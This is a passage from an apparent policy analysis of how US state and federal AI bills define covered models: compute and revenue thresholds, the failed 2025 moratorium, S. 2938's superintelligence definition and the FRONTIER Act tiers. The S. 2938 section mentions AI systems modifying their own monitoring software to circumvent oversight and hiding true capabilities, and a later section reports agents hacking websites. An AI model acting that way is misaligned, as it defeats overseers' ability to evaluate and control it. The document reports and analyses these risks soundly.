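Dropping the cost test brought in large models that are cheap to train, and there will be more of those as computing prices fall. But because revenue replaced total spending, a laboratory with little revenue so far could spend a billion dollars of its investors' money on training and still have only the light duties.

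### Illinois copies the scope and adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance, with one prominent exception: from 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must hire independent auditors every year to check whether they are complying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement when he narrowed the bill in September.

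The bill passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Tech Jack Solutions. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, though OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. The main objection in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) came from TechNet, which feared that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. TechNet was objecting to a vague duty, and the definition of a frontier model seems to have caused little trouble.

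The Illinois bill, which combined California's scope with a heavier duty, audits, passed almost unanimously and with the support of two companies it covers. This is some evidence that when a definition is familiar, legislators can debate the duties instead. But opinion about AI had also changed by then, and Illinois legislators might have passed the audits in 2026 even under a different definition. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release.

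### Why a copied definition is easy to pass

Reusing SB 53's definition probably makes a bill easier to pass because it creates little new uncertainty for the companies covered. A developer that has already worked out its status under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, knows its status in Illinois too. If Illinois had set its threshold at 5 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, a company whose largest model took 7 × 10^25 operations to train would have had duties under the Illinois law but not under SB 53. That company would have had good reason to oppose the bill, even if the lower threshold made more sense.

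Copying also weakens a standard argument against state AI laws, that companies will face a patchwork of conflicting rules. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that "aligned frameworks" in the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel", though OpenAI still preferred a federal law. Dougherty reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

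Legislators who copy a definition benefit from the negotiations that shaped it. Wiener had spent two years hearing from start-ups, open-source developers and large companies, and his final wording left out the parts they disliked most. Sponsors in Illinois could point to a large state where the definition was already law, instead of having to defend the 10^26 compute threshold from scratch or invent a revenue threshold.

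Copying California's wording is not enough on its own to pass a bill, though. MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation, counted a dozen AI safety bills in nine states in 2025, out of 1,102 bills on AI. Only California and New York enacted frontier safety laws that year. All three states that now have such a law have Democratic governors, so their votes are weak evidence of how the same wording would fare elsewhere. New York's legislature had also already passed the RAISE Act with its own definition, so California's wording helped to satisfy the governor rather than to win a majority.

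### How the threshold ages

A law that copies an older compute threshold covers more models than the threshold did when it was first set. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 no known model had passed the 10^26 operations in Biden's 2023 order, while around 20 had passed 10^25. Grok 3 passed 10^26 two months later. In the Epoch AI projection that Maldonado cites, the number of notable models above that threshold rises from roughly 30 by 2027 to more than 200 by 2030, doubling about every 13 months.

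GPT-4, the first model above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, came out in March 2023, and the total reached 20 about 21 months later. If models pass 10^26 at the same pace, about 20 should have done so by November 2026, which roughly fits a projection of 30 during 2027. An exact count is hard because developers often keep their training compute secret. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Alibaba, which did not disclose the figure for its Qwen models. Counts for 2026 therefore depend partly on outsiders' estimates, and so would a regulator's first guess about whether the law applies.

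Maldonado argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, which would impose a "compliance tax" on harmless models and make an exceptional set of rules less targeted. But 200 models do not mean 200 regulated companies, because one developer may release several models a year. A developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk covers all its frontier models, so each new model mostly adds another report.

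More seriously, the same number also becomes too high, as the EU's threshold does. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth of the threshold. No number solves both problems as long as compute is the only measure of the model, which is a good reason for the California Report's advice to make the measure itself replaceable.

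Changing these definitions will be slow. California's Department of Technology must give its first advice by January 1, 2027, and it can recommend criteria based on capability. If the legislature acted on that advice the same year, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. New York and Illinois would then need to amend their own laws to match. New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations to carry out the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these may include further reporting requirements, but the department does not clearly have the power to change the compute threshold.

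Copying the definition from state to state has made it easier to pass, but it also discourages any state from improving it first. If California adopted a better definition, companies would face different rules in different states until the others followed, and they could again object to a patchwork of state laws.

### Models that stay below the line

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing a model can cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26, but it would be well below the threshold. They suggest that regulators adjust for this reduction when counting compute. Their estimate is uncertain because it comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

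The gap matters more when a company distills someone else's model, because that company may have no duties under the law at all. If the same company trained both models, it already has duties because the larger one is a frontier model, though those duties don't cover the smaller one. Curl suggests that California might have to count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total, but concedes that tracing it would be difficult. A developer training on answers from a rival's chatbot usually can't know how much compute the rival used to train it.

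The state laws also do not count the compute that reasoning models use to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can often improve a model as much as training it with about 100 times more compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, could sometimes match one trained with 2 × 10^26. The high cost per answer would discourage everyday use, but someone planning an attack might need only a few answers.

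| Technique | How it can weaken a compute threshold | Pistillo and Villalobos's suggestion | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adds ability to a model just below the line | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute | Count all of it |
| Distillation and other reuse | Saves a factor of up to about 10 | Adjust the total for the saving | Make no adjustment |
| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | Saves 20 to 76 percent | Adjust the total for the saving | Probably count the added compute, but not the saving |
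| More computing per answer | Can replace about 99 percent of training compute | Take use into account as well as training | Ignore it |

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of these laws can answer that the revenue test matters more than the number of models above 10^26. The California committee presented the two tiers as a way to put stricter duties on better-resourced companies while keeping basic ones for everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that most of the obligations in Illinois fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Even if 200 models exceed 10^26 in 2030, a small developer will mainly have to publish a short description of each model and report serious incidents.

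A second test that a developer must also pass can only shrink the group with full duties, so it is a good answer to the complaint that the laws will cover too much, but it doesn't bring in the models they miss.

Legislators can sometimes cover models that a definition misses by drafting it more precisely. Biden's order left unclear whether computing power used for fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 added a sentence saying that it does, which New York copied.

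That sentence did not settle how the law treats companies that fine-tune other developers' models. Curl worries that if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, the law might add Alibaba's training compute to Airbnb's and treat Airbnb as a large frontier developer. This is unlikely, because the definition of a frontier developer requires that the company itself "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. But on that reading, a company could greatly improve a powerful open model with 9 × 10^25 operations of its own and still fall outside the law. As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but covering only companies with a "substantial AI development business". That could cover such a company, but companies and regulators could disagree about what "substantial" means.

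Inference compute would be even harder to write into a definition. After a model's release, a developer or user can change how much compute it uses for each answer, so the same model could be above the threshold on one setting and below it on another. A law would have to specify which setting counts.

A clause covering distillation is easier to draft, and New York's legislators have already written one. They could restore it and extend it to smaller developers, but they removed it in March 2026, nine months after passing it, to match California's law, which never had such a clause.

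## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws: a broad definition that lost 99 to 1

In spring 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still working on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing almost any law on AI. They put a ten-year moratorium into H.R. 1, President Trump's tax and budget bill. When a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, lawyers call it preemption. The federal law usually supplies its own rules, but this proposal offered no federal alternative to the laws it would have blocked, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025).

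In a moratorium, a broad definition helps the companies it covers, because it leaves them fewer state laws to obey. Start-ups, by contrast, had fought to narrow SB 1047. The governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had written or enforced the state laws had the most reason to object to the moratorium, and many of them were Republicans.

### "Any computational process"

The U.S. House bill *H.R. 1* would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term, the most contentious, meant "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

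The ice cream stand's sales spreadsheet would easily have met this definition, because it uses statistical modeling and its forecast of 112 cones influences how many the owner orders. The European Commission's guidelines probably exclude the same spreadsheet from the AI Act.

Brody (2025), in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech*, went through the definition phrase by phrase and concluded, with slight exaggeration, that it covered "any meaningful use of a computer". Everything a computer does is a computational process, and nearly all of it involves analyzing data. The word "including" makes the score and the recommendation only examples, and an output can be "material" without being the main cause of a decision. But a word processor doesn't analyze data to influence anyone's decision, and a judge might give "data analytics" a narrower meaning because of the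 more technical terms next to it. Even on a narrower reading, the definition would cover credit scores, insurance pricing and, as Techdirt's *The House GOP Quietly Slipped In An AI Law* (2025) noted, the software that platforms use to moderate content.

So the moratorium could have blocked parts of laws that aren't usually thought of as AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed dozens of examples in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. They include laws in seventeen states, among them Texas and Tennessee, that let residents opt out of automated profiling. She also listed laws against robocalls, including an Arkansas law from 1981. The robocall laws are a weaker example, because a machine that dials every number on a list produces no score and influences no decision.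 A dialer that predicts who is likely to answer would fit the moratorium's definition much better.

### Three laws under the definition

A state law that stops video platforms from using children's viewing history to choose what to show them next would regulate an automated decision system under the moratorium's definition. The platform's software learned from data, and its output is a recommendation, which the definition names. The software also replaces a decision that a child or an editor might otherwise make.

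Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people's rights in their voice and likeness against AI imitations, which matters a great deal to Nashville's musicians. A voice-cloning program produces a recording, which is hardly a "simplified output" and doesn't influence a decision, so the program would probably fall outside the definition of an automated decision system. But it would still count as an AI model, which H.R. 1 defined as software that uses AI to produce outputs from a set of inputs. Narrowing the definition of automated decision systems would therefore not have protected the ELVIS Act from the moratorium.

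San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have banned landlords from setting rents with certain software that analyzes market data and recommends a rent. This software is close to a standard example of an automated decision system, and the moratorium applied to cities as well as states.

H.R. 1 had exceptions, but they were badly drafted. One covered laws that mainly help companies deploy AI, and another covered generally applicable laws, which treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. Brody pointed out that the drafters had joined these conditions with "and", so a law had to meet both, which is nearly impossible. The House text also exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty, so a state could still have prosecuted someone under such a provision but could not have enforced a purely civil rule on the same subject.

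| Law | Covered as | Safe under the House text? | Safe under the June compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on recommending videos to children | Automated decision system | Probably not, unless it carries a criminal penalty | Doubtful, though the text mentions child online safety |
| ELVIS Act | AI model or AI system | Probably not, except for any criminal provisions | Doubtful, though the text mentions voice and likeness |
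| City bans on rent-setting software | Automated decision system | Probably not, unless they carry a criminal penalty | Probably not |

### From a ban to a funding condition

The House passed H.R. 1, which included the moratorium, by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The Senate planned to pass it through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under reconciliation, the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Gus Rossi of the Omidyar Network, a funder of AI policy work, told The Markup (2025) that this rule made the moratorium very unlikely to pass the Senate.

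Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, got around the rule by making the moratorium a condition for states to receive certain federal broadband grants. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Cruz first applied the condition to the existing $42 billion broadband fund and later only to a new $500 million fund. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the provision.

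The change in funds was important because an equal share for each of the 50 states fell from $840 million of the $42 billion to $10 million of the $500 million, which California could easily refuse in order to keep its AI laws. Cruz said the larger sum was no longer at risk, but Cantwell and other Democrats disagreed, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). The wording gave the Democrats some support, because it let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that had accepted any of the new money and then broken the pause, without clearly limiting the recovery to the new money.

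### The carve-outs and the burden clause

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, opposed the moratorium because of what it would do to her state's laws. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025). It cut the pause from ten years to five. It also let a law qualify for an exception by either helping companies deploy AI or being generally applicable, instead of having to meet both conditions. It listed laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness as examples of generally applicable laws.

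The drafters kept the exact wording of the definition of an automated decision system. They slightly broadened the definition of an AI system by adding "software" and "application" to a list that already included tools and utilities. Cruz and Blackburn had tried to address the breadth only through exceptions.

But the exceptions protected a generally applicable law only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, concluded within hours that the text probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock thought the condition probably applied to the whole list of exceptions, not just the last item, judge-made common law, because a comma separates the condition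 from the list and because common law is the item least likely to single out AI.

The new test was also vaguer than the one it replaced. Suppose a state bans all unauthorized imitations of singers, and 95 of the first 100 people sued under the law used voice-cloning software. The law treats human impersonators and software alike, as the House text required of a generally applicable law. Under the compromise, an AI company could argue that the law imposes a disproportionate burden because 95 percent of the lawsuits target AI imitations. Arnold and Bullock expected companies to bring many such challenges.

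Supporters read the same words differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* said the new list specifically named a few laws that were exempt anyway. If so, the list gave Blackburn little except reassurance, which the burden clause made uncertain.

Opponents focused on this clause, according to Axios (2025). A coalition of more than 130 organizations, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, argued that recent child-safety laws burden AI systems "by design" and would therefore lose their protection. The coalition also said that states would have to prove their laws imposed no undue burden. The text did not specify who had to prove it, so courts would have had to decide that too.

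### Why Blackburn left, and how Cruz voted against his own proposal

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night. On the Senate floor, she said there were "problems with the language" and regretted that the compromise would not protect the governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members who had raised concerns about it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn also had an objection that redrafting the exceptions could not have met. She was willing to override state laws, but she wanted federal protections first. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, she said Congress could not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, and she had filed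 an amendment to replace the entire compromise with it.

Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and blamed outside interests for its collapse. He withdrew it and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote to approve Blackburn's amendment deleting the whole provision, since many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. The Senate held a recorded vote anyway and adopted her amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote, and Cruz voted to delete his own proposal. Trump signed H.R. 1 into law on July 4 without the moratorium.

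The margin greatly overstates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Once Cruz had given up, a Republican gained nothing by voting to keep it. The Senate had split 47 to 53 along party lines on other amendments that night. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus wanted to delete the provision, they needed only four Republicans to reach 51, and they already had Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine, who co-sponsored the amendment. The moratorium could have lost 51 to 49 with most Republicans still supporting it.

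### How much of the defeat was due to breadth

The definition's breadth explains little of the Democrats' opposition. Cantwell criticized the wording at length, but she and Senator Ed Markey filed their own amendment to remove the entire provision rather than narrow the definition. Many interest groups also opposed any moratorium. Cantwell's committee staff collected 13 statements against the compromise, and only four or five criticize its wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, rejected "any moratorium" on state AI rules, and the National Conference of State Legislatures repeated its opposition to the whole proposal. Because staff selected these statements, they are weak evidence of senators' motives, but they show that clearer drafting would have left much of the opposition in place.

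The moratorium's breadth was probably a major reason some Republicans opposed it. Axios reported that Republican opponents thought their states had valuable AI laws and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. The first objection came from the moratorium's scope, since a pause limited to laws on frontier model safety would not have touched Tennessee's protections for musicians or any state's limits on children's feeds. The actual proposal covered both, so people who generally favored light regulation defended particular state laws. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

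Some of the strongest supporters of deregulation still supported the moratorium. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, and it was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, said that Blackburn had "reneged".

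The objection to the grants had more to do with the use of a budget bill. Cruz tied the pause to broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule, which gave senators from rural states a reason to oppose it whatever they thought of AI. But the budget bill also helped the moratorium advance. House members had to vote on the whole package, which passed by one vote, so a Republican who voted no over the AI provision would have endangered the party's tax cuts. Reconciliation also meant that Cruz didn't need 60 votes in the Senate. The moratorium failed when senators could vote on it separately.

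The collapse of the compromise is stronger evidence against vague wording than the final vote. Cruz had won Blackburn over by promising to exempt the laws she cared about, but she withdrew her support a day later, after lawyers and advocates argued that the burden clause cancelled the exemption. This fits the prediction that vagueness loses votes. Cruz could have exempted those laws unconditionally, but he may have worried that states would then relabel other AI rules as child-safety laws. An exemption firm enough for Blackburn would then have given up much of what the moratorium's supporters wanted.

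Even an unconditional exemption might not have kept her support for long, because she demanded federal protections first. It also would not have protected laws outside her list, such as the bans on rent-setting software or Colorado's law on automated decisions. Sponsors of federal AI bills in 2026 tried narrower preemption clauses instead.

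## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: a number for the duty, a description for superintelligence

On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would create a testing program for frontier AI in the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to take part. A compute threshold determines which developers must participate. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" much more vaguely, but uses that definition only to tell the department what to study and report to Congress.

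### Who has to take part

The bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the figure from Biden's 2023 order. Anyone who builds, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use across state or national borders must join the program. If the department asks, they must hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the parameters that training produces). Developers who haven't complied may not release the system, even as open source. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

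The bill has no revenue test. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have the same duties as Google, and a violation lasting 60 days would cost the start-up at least $60 million.

S. 2938 doesn't give a figure for a "substantial" modification, whereas SB 1047 made a company responsible for a modified model once its fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations. If Airbnb fine-tuned an open model that had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, its lawyers would have to guess whether the change counted as substantial. S. 2938 also omits the sentence in SB 53 that counts fine-tuning toward the total number of operations.

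The program's tests would estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes deception, threats to infrastructure and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes a chatbot swearing after its operator has told it not to. This breadth matters less than it would in a definition of who the bill covers, because it affects only what the testers look for.

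### The three abilities of a superintelligence

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics. A system must have all three.

The easiest ability to test is operating "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time". Researchers can time skilled people on a range of tasks and then find the longest ones an AI system completes reliably. But the bill doesn't specify how long a "long stretch" is, so a system might pass if the threshold is a day and fail if it is a month. The clause also requires "open-ended environments" and "broad objectives", which are harder to reproduce in a test with a clear score. Asking a system to run a small shop for three months would come close, though the shop's profits would depend partly on luck.

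The next characteristic is the ability to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks". A system that only equals humans would qualify, despite the word "superintelligence". Evaluators can already compare AI with people, but they would first have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or an expert in each field.

They would also have to decide how to count. Suppose a test has 100 tasks in ten fields, with 19 in each of four fields and four in each of the other six. A system that matches people on every task in the four larger fields and none of the others has matched them on 76 percent of tasks but in only 40 percent of fields. The system arguably passes because the clause reads "domains or tasks", but adding more tasks in the other six fields could reverse the result.

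The last characteristic is the hardest to test. The AI must enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". Developers can test part of this by running a system on an isolated computer, giving it access to its own code and the software that monitors it, and watching what it changes. Because the wording is so qualified, a capable coding program might easily meet this part. But the clause also requires "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", and an experiment can't settle that because it is a prediction about the world. Read literally, "unprecedented" might also exclude a second system that posed the same risks as the first.

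The phrase "can easily be modified" makes the definition broader than the three requirements suggest. A model that outperforms people at most tasks but answers only one question at a time isn't autonomous. An engineer might make it autonomous in an afternoon by connecting it to software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. Evaluators could test for this by giving a team of engineers a week and $10,000 to add the missing ability, but the department would have to choose the time and budget itself.

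In all these tests, success is more informative than failure, because a system might hide what it can do. The bill lists hiding "true capabilities" as an example of scheming.

The bill's general definition of AI also refers to "human-defined objectives", the phrase that Weitzel thought would exclude a system pursuing its own goals. A court would probably reject that reading of this bill, because the definition requires only that the technology be able to work toward objectives people set, whatever else it does.

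### Systems that meet only one definition

A system can meet either of the bill's definitions, "advanced" or "superintelligent", without meeting the other. These hypothetical models are superintelligent but not advanced.

| Hypothetical model | Advanced AI system? | Artificial superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, good only at writing advertisements | Yes | No |
| Trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, has all three abilities | Yes | Yes |
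| Distilled with 3 × 10^25 operations, has all three abilities | No | Yes |

A developer with no larger model could release the distilled model without joining the program. The Energy Department would have to advise Congress on how to prevent or manage superintelligence, but it would have no power to demand information about this model. The duties would cover the model if meeting the superintelligence definition also triggered them, but developers would then face fines of $1 million a day under a definition that depends on words such as "plausibly" and "most".

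### A rule that takes effect only if Congress approves it

S. 2938 lets the secretary of energy propose a different definition of an advanced system, but the change requires several steps:

1. The secretary writes a rule containing the new definition.
2. The secretary submits the rule to Congress.
3. Both chambers pass a joint resolution approving it.
4. The president signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto.

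This is about as hard as passing a new law. The bill provides no faster procedure for the resolution, so opponents in the Senate could insist on the usual 60 votes to end debate. Unlike the EU's threshold, the bill's threshold can't change unless legislators act.

This procedure makes the law's scope predictable. A company that trains a model with just under 10^26 operations knows that an official can't bring it under the law without a vote in Congress, and legislators know what scope they are approving. The procedure also avoids most of the legal uncertainty about delegation after *Loper Bright*, since Congress would enact the new definition itself.

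Requiring congressional approval delays new thresholds. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a threshold that the secretary proposes in 2027 and Congress approves in 2029 will be four times too high. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so there would be little time for a second attempt.

The secretary could propose replacing compute with another measure, such as capability, as the California Report recommended. But any official can already suggest a new definition to Congress, so the procedure mainly adds a finished text for members to vote on.

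### Support and opposition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works to prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI, welcomed the bill. In MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a member of its governance team, writing in a personal capacity, praised the bill's disclosure rules and its attention to superintelligence. The team member also wanted the bill to include a plan for securing international agreements and to require disclosure before developers train a system or use it internally.

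The complaint about internal use is largely right. The bill restricts only "deployment", which means giving people outside the company access, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally for years. But the bill's gap on training is smaller than the post suggests, because the definition of a covered developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of an advanced system. The department could therefore argue that it can request information before the model is finished.

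Opponents objected most to the power the bill would give the government. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* warned that the bill would take time and money away from keeping America ahead in AI, and quoted policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." Reason also described the program as one of "testing and approval", although no clause lets the department reject a model for doing badly in a test. Developers only have to participate and supply what the department requests.

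Ball's description is still partly fair. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish asking for information, so an official could delay a release by sending one request after another. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" even though it gives the department no formal power to regulate.

In March 2026 the program gained an important supporter in Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium the year before. On March 18 she released a draft of a much larger federal AI law that includes the same Energy Department program (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She became a cosponsor of S. 2938 the next day, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

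Her draft brought the program more criticism. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball is a senior fellow, argued that the program would duplicate the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models with developers' consent, and that the draft provided no new money. Its most serious argument was that sending model weights to the Energy Department would give foreign spies another place to steal them. A file of weights can fit on a thumb drive, and the department has a poor security record, with 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014 and a breach in July 2025 at a site that makes parts for nuclear weapons. A different definition of an advanced system would do little to answer this objection, because any useful definition would cover the models most worth stealing.

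### Did limiting the vague term to a study protect it?

No company's duties depend on whether its model is a superintelligence, so companies had little reason to attack the wording. Neither Reason nor the Foundation for American Innovation attacked it. The foundation did criticize unclear language where it affected liability, complaining that a copyright clause in Blackburn's draft used "derives from" without defining it.

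But opponents did attack the study's subject. Under S. 2938, the department would propose options to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization" (government ownership of AI companies or their systems). Reason called the clause ominous, and the foundation listed the equivalent provision in Blackburn's draft among its main reasons for rejecting that draft. MIRI cited the same words as proof that the sponsors took the danger seriously. Defining superintelligence with exact numbers wouldn't have changed either reaction.

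Readers also confused the study with the duties. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, listed systems that "may attain superintelligence" among those whose developers must take part, although the bill uses only the compute threshold to decide who must. A later article in Reason went further, saying Hawley wanted developers to submit their models "for potential nationalization" before release. The bill would have the department analyze nationalization as an option if superintelligence seems likely, and Congress would have to act before it could happen.

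So confining the term to a study seems to have protected its wording from complaints, but not the bill from opposition. The sponsors could have asked for "options for government oversight" and left out nationalization, which would have removed an alarming phrase that opponents could use, without changing any developer's duties. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the wording was protected, because the bill made so little progress that lobbyists had no need to read it clause by clause. A stronger test would be a bill in which similar wording decides what is illegal, as in the proposal that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

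### The push for a vote

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition could stop it. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed that referral as the latest action, and Blackburn was the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members.

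Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risks from the companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938 itself. They cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites and systems, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

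Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had already signaled that the chamber would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Neither objection concerned the bill's definitions of advanced AI or superintelligence.

S. 2938 had not become law by early December 2026, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal were also competing for attention with newer federal bills that, unlike theirs, sort developers by size.

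## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals: size tiers in Congress

Coverage under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill depends on compute alone. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, whose coverage also depended on a developer's revenue. Seven weeks later, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with different size tests. In November, Trahan released another version without Obernolte.

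### A revenue floor for every developer

The June draft ran to 269 pages and also dealt with workforce training, cybersecurity and layoffs. It took most of its rules for frontier models, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, while the draft required a company to have more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. To count as large, a developer needed more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax.

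The revenue floor exempted small start-ups, but also any well-funded laboratory with little or no revenue. A company could raise $6 billion from investors, train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and have no duties as a frontier developer until its revenue passed $50 million. Under California's SB 53, the same company would have at least the lighter duties.

The draft would also have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. FPF expected this to affect the three states' frontier laws most. For a laboratory without sales, the draft would have removed the state duties without adding federal ones. A narrow federal definition does little harm while broader state laws stay in force, but combined with preemption it deregulates every company that only the states had covered.

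### Three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no revenue floor for the lowest tier. To fall in either of the two higher tiers, a developer must meet both a revenue test and a spending test.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
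|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
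| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment |

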